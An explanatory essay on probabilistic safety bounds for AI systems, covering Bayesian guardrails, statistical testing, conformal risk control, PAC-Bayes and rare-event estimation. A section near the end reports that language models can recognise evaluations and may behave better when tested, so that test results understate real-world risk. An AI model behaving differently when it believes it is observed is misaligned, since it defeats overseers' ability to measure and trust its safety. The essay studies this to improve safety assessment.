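# Probabilistic safety guarantees for AI systems: whether they can be achieved and what they assume

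## What is a probabilistic safety guarantee, and what does it mean for one to tighten?

A probabilistic safety guarantee for an AI system is a proven upper bound on the probability that the system causes a specified harm, provided that certain assumptions hold. For example, the guarantee might be that, under those assumptions, a given action in a given situation has at most a one in ten thousand chance of leading to that harm. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* (2024), Yoshua Bengio described tests of AI systems, by contrast, as spot checks. A failed test reveals a problem, but passing every test does not rule out danger, because people may use the system under conditions that the testers never tried. Bengio proposed adding a guardrail, a check that runs while the system is in use. It estimates an upper bound on the risk of each proposed action just before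 the system takes it, and rejects the action if the bound exceeds some threshold.

In February of the same year, Bengio had suggested in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* that such bounds could improve as computing power and learning methods do. Whether that is plausible depends on what exactly improves, which takes a little probability theory to explain.

### Theories, evidence and harm

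The approach is Bayesian, which means it gives a weight to each of many explanations of the data. Each explanation, called a theory or hypothesis, is a complete probabilistic account of how the observations arise, and it also assigns a probability to harm. A theory's weight before any data arrive is its prior, and the probability it assigns to the observed data is its likelihood. Its weight after the data, the posterior, is the prior times the likelihood, rescaled so that the weights of all theories add up to one. For a theory τ and data D, P(τ | D) is proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ).

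Suppose an automated factory controller is about to raise the pressure in an old pipe. The pipe is either in good condition, worn or cracked. An acoustic sensor has just given a quiet reading, which is more likely when the pipe is in better shape.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of a quiet reading | Prior × likelihood | Posterior | Probability of harm if the pressure goes up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
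| Sound | 60% | 60% | 0.36 | 72% | 0.1% |
| Worn | 30% | 40% | 0.12 | 24% | 1% |
| Cracked | 10% | 20% | 0.02 | 4% | 30% |

The products add up to 0.50, so dividing each by 0.50 gives the posteriors. After one quiet reading, the probability of the cracked-pipe theory falls from 10% to 4%.

A realistic set of theories would be much larger. Bengio treats theories as computer programs of any length, with a prior that halves with each extra bit of program length, so simpler theories start with more weight. He wants to keep many theories because ordinary machine learning tends to settle on one, encoded in the weights of a neural network, and ignore others that fit the data just as well. Even infinite passively collected data can fit several accounts of cause and effect equally well. A system that has settled on one of them may be confidently wrong about an action nobody has tried.

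Harm is represented by a variable H that equals 1 if the specified bad event happens and 0 otherwise. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple case in which harm depends only on the state that follows the action. The probability of harm is then the sum, over all possible next states, of each state's probability under the theory times the probability that the state is harmful. If a cracked pipe bursts 40% of the time under higher pressure, and a burst injures someone 75% of the time, the probability of harm under the theory is 30%, as in the table.

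### The three parts of a guarantee

The same paper builds on a framework called "guaranteed safe AI", which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. The framework has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are unacceptable. A verifier is a procedure that checks whether an action, or a whole policy for choosing actions, violates the specification according to the world model.

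In the Bayesian version, the world model is the whole weighted collection of theories, the specification is the harm variable H, and the verifier compares an upper bound on the probability of harm with a threshold. In the pipe example, these are the table, the injury and the controller's guardrail. Bengio and colleagues concentrate on the verifier. They assume that someone has already specified harm, possibly in ordinary language, and they treat uncertainty about what the words mean as another possible difference between theories. Bengio had earlier argued against asking people to label examples of harm, because a system could too easily overfit them. He proposed that the system instead weigh all plausible meanings of "harm" in light of human culture, perhaps after a democratic process or a document such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights had clarified what kind of harm people care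 about. Nobody has shown that this works, and Bengio and colleagues call it an open question whether the larger programme of Dalrymple and colleagues can be achieved.

Verifiers also differ in strength. If a sampling procedure searches for a theory under which the action is dangerous and finds none, that is some evidence that no such theory exists. A mathematical proof that none exists would be better, and Bengio says Dalrymple intended to explore this approach.

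### Why the most alarmed member counts

Bengio and colleagues use a committee of wise people to explain how a risk can be bounded without knowing which theory is true. Each member holds a different theory, and all the theories fit the data equally well. One member has the right theory, but nobody knows which member it is. Averaging their estimates of the chance of harm amounts to a vote with equal weights. This works well if the majority agrees with the member who is right, but if that member is in the minority, the average can be far below the true probability.

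The highest estimate on the committee cannot be lower than the true probability, because one member's estimate is the true probability and the highest estimate is at least as large. The argument doesn't require knowing which member is right, but it does assume that the committee includes one who is.

In the pipe example, the theories are not equally plausible, so the average has to use the posterior weights, which gives 0.72 × 0.1% + 0.24 × 1% + 0.04 × 30%, or about 1.5%. A guardrail with a 5% threshold would allow the pressure increase if it relied on this average, but would block it if it relied on the highest estimate, 30%. For someone who accepts the prior, the average is the best single estimate, and it would be accurate over a great many pipes that matched the prior. But it does not bound the risk of this particular pipe, which may be cracked.

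Caution of this sort has an obvious price. Among millions of theories there will be one that predicts disaster from any action whatever, and a guardrail that listened to every theory would never let anything happen. The maximum therefore has to run over plausible theories only, which means drawing a line somewhere on the posterior. For the pipe, let the line be 1%. The cracked-pipe theory, at 4%, still counts and the bound is 30%. (The published theorems use more careful rules for what counts as plausible.)

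Finance has used this kind of reasoning for decades, and Bengio and colleagues say that risk-management practice inspired their question, citing the textbook by McNeil, Frey and Embrechts. The underlying theory goes back to *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999), which set out four properties that a sensible measure of financial risk should have and called measures with those properties coherent. It also argued that scenario-based methods are a universal way of producing coherent measures. A scenario is a probability distribution over what the market might do. According to *Simulation of Coherent Risk Measures Based on Generalized Scenarios* (2007), a coherent risk measure equals the maximum expected loss under several such distributions. The approach is still being developed. Wang and Ziegel (2021) propose new scenario-based measures, including "Max" versions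 of two standard measures, value at risk and expected shortfall.

If harm counts as a loss of 1 and no harm as a loss of 0, the expected loss under a theory is the probability of harm under that theory, and the committee's highest estimate is a maximum expected loss in the financial sense. In finance, though, a bank or its regulator can choose a list of stressful scenarios and require enough capital to survive the worst of them, without claiming that any of them is true. A bound on the actual risk of an AI system's action depends on the claim that one of the scenarios is true. The data also largely determine which scenarios are considered, through the posterior.

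### The proposal of February 2024

Bengio started by asking whether enough computing power could help people design a provably safe AI of human level or beyond. He first describes an ideal system that somehow keeps track of every plausible theory. Before each action, it looks for a theory whose posterior, multiplied by the probability of harm under that theory, exceeds a threshold, and it rejects the action if it finds one. If there is no such theory, the action can go ahead, because the correct theory is among the plausible ones and so doesn't predict serious harm either. The threshold has to be low because it applies to a product. In the cracked pipe example, the danger under the theory is 30%, but the product is 4% × 30%, or 1.2%.

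No real computer can examine an infinite set of theories, so Bengio would train a large neural network to estimate the required probabilities. Making the network larger and training it for longer can improve its accuracy, even without more observations. The stated aim is for safety guarantees to "converge to an exact upper bound on risk" as available computation and the efficiency of learning methods increase.

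The argument assumes that the data are genuine and not consistently erroneous, since otherwise the posterior could lead to completely wrong conclusions. It also assumes that a correct hypothesis is in the set under consideration. Bengio thinks it is reasonable to expect this if the set contains programs of every size and form, and he assumes that the correct hypothesis is short enough to have a decent prior probability.

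But he hedges on the second point. The hypothesis he relies on is the correct one "or at least the best hypothesis that a human could conceive". If the best hypothesis people could conceive is wrong about some action, the system can consult it faithfully and still do harm, because the argument shows only that the system will be as cautious as that hypothesis warrants.

### True risk, ideal bound and computed bound

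It helps to keep three numbers apart when reading claims about convergence.

- The **true risk** is the probability of harm under the true theory, the one that actually generates the observations. Nobody knows it.
- The **ideal bound** is the upper bound that an exact calculation would yield from the data at hand and the chosen prior.
- The **computed bound** is the approximation to the ideal bound that a real system reaches with finite computation.

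*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from LawZero, the non-profit research organisation that Bengio founded, makes a related distinction between the true probabilities P*, the exact posterior P_n given n observations, and the trained network's output Q. According to the paper, P_n can be mistaken because there is too little data, the prior is bad or the set of theories leaves out the true one, while Q differs from P_n because computation is limited. To get a bound from these probabilities, one looks for the worst plausible theory. Doing this with P_n gives the ideal bound, and doing it with Q gives the computed bound.

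More computation closes the gap between the computed bound and the ideal bound. In the follow-up to his proposal, Bengio stressed that this convergence requires "only" unlimited computation, not unlimited data, so more computation could give tighter safety bounds. But a bound can rise as it becomes more accurate, which people wouldn't ordinarily call tightening. Suppose the network wrongly gives the cracked-pipe theory a posterior of 0.2% when the exact value is 4%. The theory falls below the 1% cutoff, the worn-pipe theory is the next worst, and the computed bound is 1%. Further training corrects the error and raises the computed bound to 30%. Before the correction, the guardrail would have approved an action that may carry a 30% risk.

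A bound tightens in the ordinary sense when the system adds an allowance for its own approximation error and then reduces it. Bengio suggests confidence intervals around the estimates for this purpose. The controller might start with a bound of 45%, which falls towards 30% as the allowance shrinks. This is safe at every stage only if the allowance covers the error. A bound is sound if it is never below the quantity it bounds, however early the computation stops. Convergence alone does not guarantee this, because an estimate can approach its limit from below.

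No amount of computation changes the ideal bound. After one quiet reading it is 30%, whether the pipe is cracked or sound. If it is sound, the true risk is 0.1% and the bound is 300 times too high. So "exact", in Bengio's phrase, describes the bound. A fully converged system has correctly computed what follows from these data and this prior, but the result may be far from the actual risk.

Bringing the ideal bound closer to the true risk requires more data or better theories. If the sensor gives a second quiet reading, independent of the first given the state of the pipe, the posterior of the cracked-pipe theory falls to about 1.5%. A third such reading lowers it to about 0.5%, which is below the threshold, so the ideal bound drops from 30% to 1%. Readings that are equally likely for sound and cracked pipes would not change the posterior, however many there were.

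The bound also depends heavily on its assumptions. If the sensor is stuck and gives quiet readings even though the pipe is cracked, the exact calculation yields a bound of 1% after three readings, while the true risk is 30%. If the real danger is a faulty seal that would fail half the time, and none of the theories includes it, the ideal bound is again below the true risk, and perfect computation would not correct it. In the LawZero paper, Bengio and colleagues state their safety result relative to P_n, not P*. They treat whether the posterior captures the relevant hazards at all as a separate question, which their theorems do not settle.

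Even with genuine data and the true theory in the set, the bound can fail by chance. A cracked pipe gives three quiet readings in a row with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 1 in 125, and the controller then has a bound of 1% on a risk of 30%. Bengio and colleagues therefore say that their inequalities hold only with some probability. Such a guarantee contains two probabilities, the bound on the chance of harm and the chance that the data are misleading enough for the bound to fail. Lowering one generally raises the other. Moving the plausibility line from 1% to 5% would lower the controller's bound to 1% after a single quiet reading, but a cracked pipe gives a quiet first reading one time in five.

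## How much can testing alone guarantee?

The pipe controller's bound was only as reliable as its list of theories. A tester can avoid needing such a list by running the system many times and counting the failures. The count bounds the failure rate, whatever causes the failures, if the test cases are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases the system will handle in use and the system does not change.

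### The rule of three

Suppose a system causes harm in a fraction p of cases. Each independent test passes with probability 1 − p, so n tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which all n tests would have a 5% chance of passing. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, 3,000 clean tests support a bound of 0.1%.

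The 95% describes the testing method. If the true failure rate were above 0.1%, a run of 3,000 clean tests would happen less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which nobody can calculate without a prior. Raising the confidence to 99.9% takes about 6,900 clean tests, or 2.3 times as many, but showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many.

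To support a bound of one failure per billion hours, a tester needs about 3 billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one machine. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives this bound as the most frequently quoted requirement for catastrophic failures in civil airliners, though the rule as written excluded software faults. The paper also points out that the requirement isn't extravagant, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

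### Why very low failure rates are out of reach

In the same year, the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli made a more detailed case against testing in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They consider a system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10 billion hours on average before it fails. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies, and they say that budgets rarely allow more than ten.

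Developers also repair programs as they test them, and reliability growth models use the record of earlier failures and repairs to estimate the current failure rate. Butler and Finelli fitted one of these models to six programs from an older experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on 0.08% after the sixth, but the target was about 3 failures per 10¹⁵ inputs. Even if the trend continued perfectly, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

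They found one kind of system that avoids this problem. If a program receives one input a day in service and a tester can run each input in a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.3 years. But slow systems usually do more work per input, and somebody also has to check whether each output is right.

Littlewood and Strigini reach much the same conclusion by a Bayesian route. For an observer who starts with no knowledge of the failure rate, they derive the probability that a program will survive another t hours after t₀ hours without failure as t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An even chance of lasting a billion hours requires a billion hours without failure first. Someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours but will test for only 1,000 has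 to believe more or less from the start that the program is that reliable.

The developers' track record gives only limited support for that belief. If we start out similarly ignorant about their success rate, n successes in n earlier projects give the next project a success probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten perfect projects, the eleventh still has a one in twelve chance of falling short, and this assumes that it is the same kind of project.

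### Adding prior knowledge cautiously

Strigini and others have since developed a partial reply, called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can defend. Infinitely many priors fit those beliefs, and the assessor uses the one that gives the least favourable answer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this method to self-driving cars. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. A widely cited RAND Corporation study found that a self-driving car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, the figure given by the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

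Suppose the developers aimed at a rate 100 times lower than the human one, and that checks before road testing justify a confidence θ that they succeeded. Call their goal ε and the human rate p. After n miles without a death, the worst-case posterior confidence that the car's rate is no higher than p is

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The formula comes from a prior that puts all the doubt just above p, where failure-free miles do the least to reduce it. The car needs 69 million miles if θ = 90%, a quarter of RAND's figure, and 476 million if θ = 10%.

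So the method can save a lot of testing, but only if the assessor can justify the 90%. This prior knowledge also can't support a bound below ε, however far the car drives, because the assessor has said nothing about rates lower than the goal.

Updates are a further difficulty. Zhao and colleagues consider replacing a version that has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is 80% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 170 million clean miles of its own. If the assessor is 99% sure, it needs 19 million. When developers retrain an AI system every few months, evidence about an old version could lose much of its value before anyone has collected enough of it.

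Salako and Muhammad (2025) extend the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. They let the assessor assign probabilities to any number of ranges of the failure rate, and derive the lowest resulting probability that the software will handle its next m tasks without failure. They also cite earlier results in which small departures from independence between tests significantly changed the answer. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), Bishop and colleagues have combined the approach with staged deployment, in which a small early release limits the risk while safe operation builds the case for a larger one. This seems closer to how companies release products than a single verdict before launch, though it also makes the public part of the test.

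### Choosing a guardrail's setting from data

A guardrail has a setting that somebody must choose, and test data can help with that too. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a method for this in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Let λ be the strictness of the guardrail, and let L_i(λ) be the loss on case i, somewhere between 0 and 1. For example, the loss might be 1 if the guardrail lets a harmful action through and 0 otherwise. The loss must never go up as the guardrail gets stricter. Given n calibration cases with average loss R̂_n(λ) and a target risk α, the method picks the smallest λ for which

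[n/(n + 1)] × R̂_n(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next case is then at most α. To prove this, we can suppose that the next case has already arrived and choose the smallest λ at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order doesn't change their joint distribution, they all have the same expected loss at this λ, so the next case's expected loss is at most α. In practice the next loss is unknown, so the rule uses the worst value, 1, in its place, which is where the extra 1/(n + 1) comes from. The resulting setting is equally strict or stricter, and a stricter setting can't raise the loss.

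With 999 calibration cases and a target of 1%, the rule accepts a setting that lets through at most nine harmful actions. Because the average loss cannot be negative, no setting can satisfy the inequality if α is below 1/(n + 1). The minimum target is therefore 0.1% for 999 cases, and a target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 cases. For targets below the minimum, *NL2RCtrl* (2026) describes a convention of falling back on the strictest setting, which for a guardrail may mean blocking everything.

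The floor is about a third of the bound the rule of three gives for the same number of clean tests. It is lower because conformal risk control bounds an average, over possible calibration sets as well as future cases, with no separate confidence level. The risk for a particular calibration set, or for one kind of case, may be higher than α. If 1% of pipes are cracked, a guardrail could approve a disastrous pressure increase on every cracked pipe and still meet a 1% target.

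*Conformal Risk Training* (2025) extends the method to the average loss in the worst fraction of cases, but the guarantee still requires exchangeable cases and a loss that only rises or only falls as the setting increases. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that many losses of practical interest have no setting to adjust, and instead adjusts the policy the system uses to choose its actions.

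### Bounds for systems that learned from the data

The methods so far use fresh cases. PAC-Bayes bounds ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct") allow the same data to train a predictor and to bound its error. Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a distribution P over possible predictors. Training then produces another distribution, Q, from which the system draws the predictor it uses. In a common form of the bound, for n i.i.d. examples and a loss between 0 and 1, every Q satisfies the following with probability at least 1 − δ:

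true error ≤ measured error + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)].

Both errors are averages over predictors drawn from Q. KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved Q away from P.

With n = 10,000, a divergence of 50 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(4,000), or about 8.3. Adding the divergence gives 58.3, and dividing by 20,000 gives 0.0029, whose square root is 0.054. The bound therefore adds about 5.4 percentage points to the measured error, so a predictor that errs on 1% of the examples gets a bound of 6.4%. To reduce this addition to 0.1 points at the same divergence, the developer would need about 31 million examples. When the measured error is zero, a sharper version of the bound gives about 0.6% for the original 10,000 examples, which is still far above one in a million.

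P and Q are distributions over predictors and need not express anyone's beliefs about the world, although people often call them the prior and the posterior. The bound holds even if P is a bad guess, but the divergence is then large and the bound loose. In the Bayesian approach, by contrast, a prior that leaves out the true theory can make the bound false.

Neither PAC-Bayes nor conformal risk control needs realizability, the assumption that the true theory is in the set under consideration. Both can therefore account for causes of failure that no engineer has thought of, such as the faulty seal that defeated the pipe controller. If one pipe in a hundred has such a seal, about one in a hundred randomly chosen test pipes will too, and the failures it causes will be counted.

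But that works only if the test pipes resemble the pipes in service and the records are genuine, so an assumption about sampling replaces the assumption about theories. Littlewood and Strigini noted that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to use tests in one environment to predict its reliability in another.

### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

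Even a representative sample may be much too small. Language models answer billions of queries a day. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) expect events that developers never saw in testing to become prominent in deployment. One response is to get more information from each test than whether the model passed or failed.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both produced a refusal may have very different elicitation probabilities, and most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest ones. The researchers found that if p is the highest elicitation probability among n queries, −ln p falls roughly as a power of n. Suppose −ln p is 8 for the worst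 of 100 queries and 4 for the worst of 1,000, giving probabilities of 0.03% and 1.8%. If −ln p keeps halving with each tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 100,000 will elicit the behaviour 37% of the time. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extends it.

In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They treated small subsets as evaluations and larger ones as deployments, and tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

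These forecasts are useful, but they fall below the truth a third of the time, so they aren't upper bounds. Unlike the rule of three, the method assumes that the extremes keep following the same curve beyond the data. The experiments extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude. The evaluation and deployment queries came from the same source, so the results don't cover users who change their behaviour or attackers who adapt to the model.

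The probability that a request elicits a harmful reply can be tiny. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests when it returned only its most likely answer, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples per request.

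Sampling 10,000 answers for every request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often, sampled from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted average estimates the original model's rate of harm. It matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities around one in ten thousand. However, small, innocuous rewordings of a request could shift its probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording is not a reliable estimate for another.

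Wu and Hilton studied even rarer events in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They asked how likely a small transformer is to produce one particular token as its top choice when the input comes from a known distribution. Parulekar and Liu (2026) use the same set-up in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹, which are too small to estimate practically by ordinary sampling. They found that importance sampling over inputs often finds no input that triggers the rarest outputs, and then estimates their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton's alternative method recombines pieces of the model's internal activations as if they were independent. It avoids the zeros but tends to overestimate the probabilities.

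Parulekar and Liu propose estimating the rare event's probability through a chain of less rare events. Nine steps, each with a conditional probability of 10%, give an event with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and the sampler only has to estimate one 10% probability at a time. The new estimator had less bias in most of their tests, but its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution matches the model's real activations. When they penalised underestimates heavily, the older method could score better because it tends to overestimate. For a safety bound, overestimating the risk seems better than underestimating it, and an estimate of zero is about the worst possible outcome.

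Methods that seek out failures may also be dangerous to use if the failures are severe and the system under test can act in the world, because these methods cause many failures during the evaluation itself (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026).

### When the system can recognise a test

Unlike a car on a test track, a language model might behave better because it is being tested. If it does, the tests sample only its behaviour under test.

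Suppose a model recognises 95% of tests and never causes harm in those, but causes harm in 1% of the cases it treats as real. Its failure rate in testing is then 0.05%, so it has about a 22% chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. If it does, the tester will report an upper bound of 0.1% on a risk that is actually 1%. If the model could not recognise tests, it would have practically no chance of passing all 3,000. If it recognised every test, it would always pass, and adding more tests would not help.

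Current models can at least partly tell evaluations from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark that tested nine frontier models on this task, using 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of models acting as agents. A score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 0.83 means that, given a random test and a random real case, the model rates the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the internal representations of all six models studied, with scores above 0.7. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of one frontier model's alignment. The model remarked so often that it was being tested that the evaluator considered the results unreliable.

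The evidence is more mixed on whether models act differently when they recognise a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study by Sheshadri and colleagues in which only five of 25 models had compliance rates that differed by more than 1 percentage point between the two contexts. It also cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that mentioned being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. These results are only partly reassuring. *EvalDetectBench* points out that what a model writes about being tested gives only a lower bound on what it recognises, and a gap of 1 percentage point is 10,000 times as large as a target of one in a million.

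The sampling assumption is hard to check even for ordinary software, but a tester who makes the inputs realistic can expect the program to process them as it would in real use. If an AI model can detect tests, the tester must also ensure that the model can't distinguish the inputs from real use, which may become harder as models improve.

### What tightens these bounds

After 3,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate, using only simple arithmetic. In the terms used for the Bayesian approach, the computed bound already equals the ideal bound, so more computation on the same results can't improve it. Another 27,000 clean tests would lower it to 0.01%. The floor in conformal risk control likewise depends only on the number of calibration cases.

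Computation can help slightly more with PAC-Bayes, since a longer search may find a Q with a lower measured error or a smaller divergence. But even at zero divergence, the form given above adds 2.0 percentage points to the measured error with 10,000 examples, and only more examples can reduce that. Computation also helps when it produces new tests, as when Angell and colleagues draw more answers from a model. Those answers are new evidence about what the model will write, but no number of them can show whether an old pipe can take the pressure.

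## How can harm be bounded when nobody knows which theory is true?

Predicting whether an old pipe can take the pressure requires a theory about pipes, and nobody knows which theory is true. Bengio and colleagues solve a simple version of this problem in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, released in August 2024 and published at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in July 2025. They prove that, after enough independent observations, a certain rule for choosing a pessimistic theory gives a harm probability at least as high as the true one.

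The result requires a countable set of theories, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. No two theories may give the same probabilities to all observations. The true theory, τ*, must be on the list with a prior above zero, and each observation must be an independent draw from it. Bengio and colleagues call the independence assumption unrealistic and prove a looser bound for observations that depend on one another.

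### How observations separate two theories

Suppose a sensor either gives a signal or stays silent at each reading, and there are only two theories about the machine it monitors.

| Theory | Prior | Probability of a signal | Probability of harm from the proposed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| True theory | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| Rival | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The log-odds, the natural logarithm of the true theory's posterior divided by the rival's, are a convenient measure of how the two theories compare after each reading. They start at ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6. By Bayes' rule, each reading z adds ln[P(z | τ*) / P(z | τ)], where τ* is the true theory and τ is the rival. A signal is three times as likely under the true theory, so it adds ln 3, or 1.099. Silence is slightly less likely under the true theory, so it subtracts 0.251. Signals occur 30% of the time, so the average change per reading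 is 0.3 × 1.099 − 0.7 × 0.251, or about 0.154.

This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rival from the true theory:

D(τ*‖τ) = Σ P(z | τ*) × ln[P(z | τ*) / P(z | τ)],

where the sum runs over all possible observations z. (The same quantity appears in PAC-Bayes bounds.) It is zero if the two theories give identical probabilities to the observations and positive otherwise. So the log-odds rise on average against every distinct rival, however strongly the prior favoured it. By the law of large numbers, the total rise after t readings is close to t times the divergence when t is large, and the rival's posterior shrinks roughly exponentially. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) derives exponential rates of this kind under much weaker conditions than independence.

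### From one rival to infinitely many

This is nearly the whole proof for a finite list. Each rival eventually falls behind the true theory for good, and once the last one has, the true theory stays ahead of them all. *Posterior concentration and fast convergence rates for generalized Bayesian learning* (2021) uses the law of large numbers in the same way for a finite set of hypotheses. But with an infinite list, there may be no time by which every rival has fallen behind, because another rival may always take longer.

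Bengio and colleagues therefore rely on a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1949. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) gives a complete proof. Suppose the true theory is drawn at random from the prior and then generates the observations. Each theory's posterior changes as observations arrive, but its expected next value always equals its present value. This makes the posterior a martingale, and a martingale that stays between 0 and 1 must eventually converge. The long-run frequencies of the observations also reveal their true probabilities. Because no two theories agree on all of these probabilities, only one theory fits the frequencies, and its posterior converges to 1 while the others converge to 0.

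The theorem can fail only for theories whose combined prior is zero. On a countable list, a theory with a prior above zero can't be one of them. So if τ* has a prior above zero, the posterior converges on it with probability 1, even if τ* was not drawn at random.

That is the first part of Proposition 3.1 in the paper. The second part follows from it, because from some number N of observations onwards, the posterior of τ* stays above one half. The other theories together then have less than one half, so τ* is the most probable theory from then on.

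### Choosing a cautious theory

The rule multiplies each theory's posterior by h(τ), the probability of harm from the proposed action under theory τ. It then picks the theory with the largest product and returns that theory's harm probability. In the pipe example, the cracked-pipe theory has the largest product after one quiet reading, so the rule returns 30%. This rule uses the product only to choose the theory, whereas Bengio's earlier proposal compared the product with a threshold.

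Proposition 3.3 guarantees that after some finite N the reported value is at least h(τ*). To see why, call the chosen theory τ̃. It has the largest product, so

P(τ̃ | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) × h(τ*).

After N observations τ* is the most probable theory, so replacing P(τ̃ | D) with P(τ* | D) can't make the left-hand side smaller:

P(τ* | D) × h(τ̃) ≥ P(τ* | D) × h(τ*).

Dividing both sides by P(τ* | D), which is above zero, gives h(τ̃) ≥ h(τ*).

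Lemma 3.2 states this argument for any bounded, non-negative quantity that depends on the theory and the data, not only harm. N comes from Proposition 3.1 and is the same for all such quantities, so after N the inequality holds simultaneously for every action and every definition of harm.

Once τ* is the most probable theory, however, a system could get exactly the right answer by using that theory's harm probability, so the extra caution is useful mainly before that point. The first inequality holds at every stage, and it implies that the reported harm probability can be k times too low only if the chosen theory is at least k times as probable as τ*.

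In the sensor example, the rival starts with such a lead. Its product is 0.99 × 0.001, or 0.00099, against 0.01 × 0.02, or 0.0002, for the true theory. The rule therefore selects the rival and gives a harm probability of 0.001, which is 20 times too low. Even the posterior average, about 0.0012, would be slightly more cautious.

The rule switches to the true theory when the rival is less than 20 times as probable, so the log-odds must rise from −4.6 to about −3.0. At 0.154 per reading, this takes 10 or 11 readings. The true theory needs about 30 readings to become more probable than the rival, so in this case looking for a cautious theory corrects the error about 20 readings sooner than relying on the most probable theory.

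The rule can also greatly overstate the danger. Suppose that for another action the true theory gives a harm probability of one in a million, while the rival predicts certain harm. The rule's estimate will stay at 100% until the true theory is a million times as probable as the rival, which takes about 120 readings. If the true probability of harm is exactly zero, the true theory's product is always zero, so the rule will keep choosing a theory that predicts harm, if there is one, however improbable that theory becomes. Bengio and colleagues list limiting this overcaution as an open problem.

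### Nobody can tell when the bound starts to hold

The figure of 10 or 11 readings comes from the average drift, but actual sequences vary a lot. The binomial distribution gives the chance that the rule still picks the rival after a given number of readings.

| Readings | Chance that the reported value is still 20 times too low |
|---|---|
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 24% |
| 50 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.9% |

The rule can also go from a wrong report to a correct one and back again. Two signals in the first two readings raise its report to 0.02, but three readings without a signal then lower it back to 0.001. In this example, the bound holds permanently only after the last wrong report, and someone watching the reports can't know whether a wrong report was the last.

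So N exists with probability 1, but its value depends on the true theory and on the sequence of observations. Bengio and colleagues say informally that the cautious theory can be treated as an upper limit "once we have seen enough i.i.d. data". Proposition 3.3 doesn't give a way to work out how much is enough, so a user with ten million observations can't conclude from it that the bound already holds.

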